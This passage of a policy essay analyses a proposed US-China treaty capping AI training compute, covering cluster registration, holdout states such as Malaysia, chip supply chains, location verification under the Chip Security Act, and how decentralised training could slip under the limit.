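The United States and China would run the system through a council in which each has a veto. Other countries could join the treaty, and the two founders could add members to the council. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China could hardly sign a treaty that treats it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

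Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to new chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the hardware. A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large clusters.

One weakness is that the council must agree unanimously to inspect a suspected hidden site. This rule would let China block an inspection in China, or the United States block one in Texas. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, on whistleblowers and on the inspectors already at registered sites.

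The deadline is also doubtful. The main text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix has a slower timetable for small ones:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

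The slower timetable for registering smaller clusters makes sense if each cluster works alone, because it would be registered before it could finish training a prohibited model. The timetable fails if the owners of many small clusters can combine them, which recent training methods make easier.

### Testing the argument that dispersal defeats a cap

Critics of a cap can argue that when AI data centres are spread across many countries, more governments have to agree, any that refuse will attract customers, and it becomes harder to find out who owns the chips.

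A cap on AI computing would need the cooperation of fewer governments than a list of countries with AI chips would suggest. Hawkins and colleagues found such chips in the public clouds of 33 countries, but most large sites are in far fewer. In June 2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI site in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. All of Europe's major reported sites together appeared to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana.

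But one country's refusal could be enough to defeat a cap. If DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, really has 584,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour and 10²⁶ in two days, on the same assumptions as the table. A treaty that covered every country except Malaysia would then not prevent computations of that size. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

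A country that refused to join the treaty would be able to sell access to data centres without inspectors. Chinese buyers already pay several times the legal price for smuggled servers, and a developer facing a worldwide ban might pay even more for such access. But the developer's own government could still prosecute it. An American company that trained a prohibited model in a non-member country would be breaking American law, so the host could openly serve only customers from other countries outside the treaty.

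A host country that stayed out of the treaty would also struggle to keep its data centres running, because its chips would wear out or become obsolete within several years and treaty members would not normally sell it replacements. Holdouts would therefore be most dangerous in the first few years, while their existing chips still worked. If the host joined, its data centres could keep earning money by running existing models. For Malaysia, that is a much better offer than a limit that left its data centres empty.

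Unclear ownership matters less for a cap than for export controls. BIS needs to know whether a buyer has a Chinese parent company, but a treaty inspector mainly needs to know where the chips are and what they are used for. Epoch AI found Nusajaya from satellite images without knowing who owned its chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

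Small sites could overwhelm the inspectors even if every owner were honest. Suppose 1% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 were in clusters of 100. That would make 1,500 sites, while the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The draft would let owners move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely. This would reduce the number of visits, but a lot of hardware would have to be moved.

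### A supply chain with few entrances

Data centres have spread much more than the factories that supply them. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain as of November 2025. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three TSMC plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

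More companies now design AI chips. Google, which designs its own, holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But the growing number of designers hasn't widened the bottleneck in chip production much, because nearly all advanced AI chips are still packaged in Taiwan.

A limit on new chips would therefore need the cooperation of only a few governments, mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered site. They could usually tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same factory because AI chips have large amounts of fast memory. A 1987 missile treaty offers some precedent. For 13 years, it allowed American and Soviet inspectors to check vehicles leaving certain factories.

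The draft would also let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. That would stop a country from building up a large stock under the treaty and then leaving.

In the long run, the narrow supply chain is a good answer to the worry about holdouts, because countries outside the treaty could not easily replace their chips. But it does nothing about chips already installed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from these depends on how many are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. For a cap on training, they are right, so the problem won't shrink just because new chips outnumber old ones, as some people expect it to.

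### China as a second source

China is the main exception because it makes AI chips that don't depend on TSMC, but these are still a fairly small share of the world's stock. If China had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and roughly a third of that was smuggled, at most about 1 million were Chinese-made, or 7% of the world total. The true figure is lower because the remaining two-thirds also includes chips that Nvidia sold to China legally.

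China has had few chips to export because its own developers are short of computing power, but that may be starting to change. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a page on a Swedish news site that publishes AI-written articles, carried a headline on 9 December 2026 about Malaysia building two national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. If the Chinese system uses Huawei's chips, Malaysia will have a second supplier, though probably a small one at first.

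Even small chip exports could undermine a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents performs that many operations in 12 days, and China could supply that much computing power with 2,000 to 4,000 of its current chips. Whether China joins the treaty therefore matters more than one would expect from its market share. If it stayed out, it could supply every other country outside the treaty, but as a member it would stop those sales and open its factories to inspectors.

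American policy makes this harder to arrange. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes a supporter who said the act would keep the most advanced equipment from China. That should slow the growth of an independent chip supply and leave fewer factories to inspect. But it also gives China a strong reason to make its own equipment and to distrust an inspection system that the United States helps to run.

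### Reaching foreign sites through the companies that run them

A government can also influence foreign data centres through its own companies. Richardson and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for data centre operators to help enforce AI rules. A cloud company could keep records of who rents how much computing, check them against what developers declared, and cut off customers who exceeded the limit.

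The United States could use this method much more widely than China. Among projects outside the United States with a known operator, American companies ran about 75% by investment value. Chinese companies ran projects making up 5% of the total value, and their foreign business was mostly in African and South Asian countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. Richardson and colleagues could link investment only to Chinese operators in eight countries, and only to American operators in 26.

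Both governments have laws that make their companies hand over data they hold abroad. The American law, the CLOUD Act, gives no authority over the computers, so a cap would need new legislation. If following American orders became too costly, the owner of a foreign site could sell it to a local company, and the United States would lose its authority over the operator.

A joint policy would reach most of the world's AI compute. About 72% is in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies run 56% of the rest by value, the two governments would have some legal authority over

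0.72 + 0.10 + (0.18 × 0.56) ≈ 92%.

This figure shares the weaknesses of the operator data and also misses Chinese tenants. DayOne is Singaporean, but China could give orders to ByteDance, which probably rents most of Nusajaya. Other sites would be out of reach of both the American and Chinese governments. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

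The remaining 8% would have been about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That is too little to challenge the American lead but more than enough to break the treaty's limit. The two governments would still have some influence over these sites, though mainly through future deliveries, because every AI project whose chips Richardson and colleagues could identify included American-designed GPUs.

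### Checking where a chip is

Regulators could learn more about installed chips if they could verify where the chips are. The usual proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

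A chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. The chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. This method of locating chips also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another computer.

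The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check for smuggling using this or another method. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States needed to be confident that exported chips didn't end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

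By 9 December 2026, the bill was part of the annual defence bill but was not yet law. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. That would give the November 2026 rule a firmer legal basis.

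The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. An attestation is only a signed promise, and a smuggler would be willing to sign a false one. The office expects BIS to need ten more employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $2.4 million a year, which is less than a single B300 server can cost on the grey market in Shenzhen.

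Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Prosecutors say that smugglers used replica servers to pass US inspections, and advance notice would make this easier. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the bill's requirement.

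Chip companies question whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't put this in writing or respond to requests for comment.

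Location tracking could help with the treaty's register, but the American bill applies only to exported chips, so it would miss the 72% of AI compute in the United States and the chips that China makes for itself. Owners of older chips might refuse to install the necessary software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls strong enough to resist a hostile government would take two to five years to develop.

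### What a location leaves out

Knowing that a chip hasn't gone to China may be enough for export controls, but a cap on training also requires inspectors to know what the chip is doing. A location check can't show this, because it gives the same result whether a chip in Johor, Malaysia, is recommending videos or training a language model.

The treaty is meant to use a technical difference between training and running a model. In training, thousands of chips normally exchange corrections to the model after every step. When a finished model answers users, small groups of chips can work independently. If inspectors replaced the fast links between groups with slow ones, a data centre could keep serving users but would struggle to train a large model.

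This check reveals little about dangerous uses of a finished model, such as using it to speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. The slow links could also become less effective at preventing training, because developers are learning to train with much less communication.

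### Training one model at many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large companies have already combined several data centres to train leading models, and gives Google's Gemini and OpenAI as examples. Those sites are big enough for inspectors to find, so a cap could still cover them. Training across many small sites over the ordinary internet would be much harder to detect. Start-ups working on this kind of training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

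The main obstacle is the amount of data the sites have to exchange. A full set of 16-bit corrections for a model with 72 billion parameters (weights) takes 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 19 minutes, which is far too slow if the sites have to do it after every step.

Developers get around this by letting each site train separately for many steps before combining results. They also compress what they send. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes storing each number with fewer bits and sending only the most important corrections. Each site can save what it left out and add it to a later message. Compressing the data by a factor of 100 would cut the transfer time to about 12 seconds.

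These methods have moved beyond small experiments. CocktailSGD used compression to refine existing models with up to 20 billion parameters. Covenant AI has since used a related method in Covenant72B, a decentralised training run for a model with 72 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 2.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text), a modest amount for such a large model, takes about 10²⁴ operations.

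The draft treaty tries to prevent this by limiting an unregistered cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Training usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model would need about 1,150 gigabytes and just fit. Larger models would need further memory-saving techniques or have to be split between sites. The draft also treats chips that work together as one cluster even if they are far apart, which would make the arrangement illegal but no easier to find.

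Compression makes the corrections less accurate, so a dispersed developer needs more computing to train an equally good model. But even a large loss of efficiency would offer little protection at the treaty's limit. A group that secretly linked 100 clusters of 16 H100s, which would have cost about $50 million in 2025, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week if it lost no efficiency. If half its computing were wasted, it would need about two weeks, which is still long before the appendix expects governments to have registered clusters that small.

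The same group would need four years to perform 10²⁶ useful operations if half its computing were wasted. With 1,000 clusters, it could do this in about five months, but the chips would cost $500 million and the group would have to hide them in a thousand places. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid registration. This would be fairly easy under a limit of 10²⁴ operations and much harder under one of 10²⁶.

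A cap that covered only large sites could therefore work for a while if governments set the limit near 10²⁶ operations. It would need far fewer inspections than the MIRI draft and would leave universities and small companies alone. But if better algorithms keep cutting the operations needed for training to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only 10²⁴ in about four years. This is why the draft would also ban research into more efficient training, including methods that use scattered chips. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on data centres, and it would come too late to stop the spread of compression methods that developers have already published.
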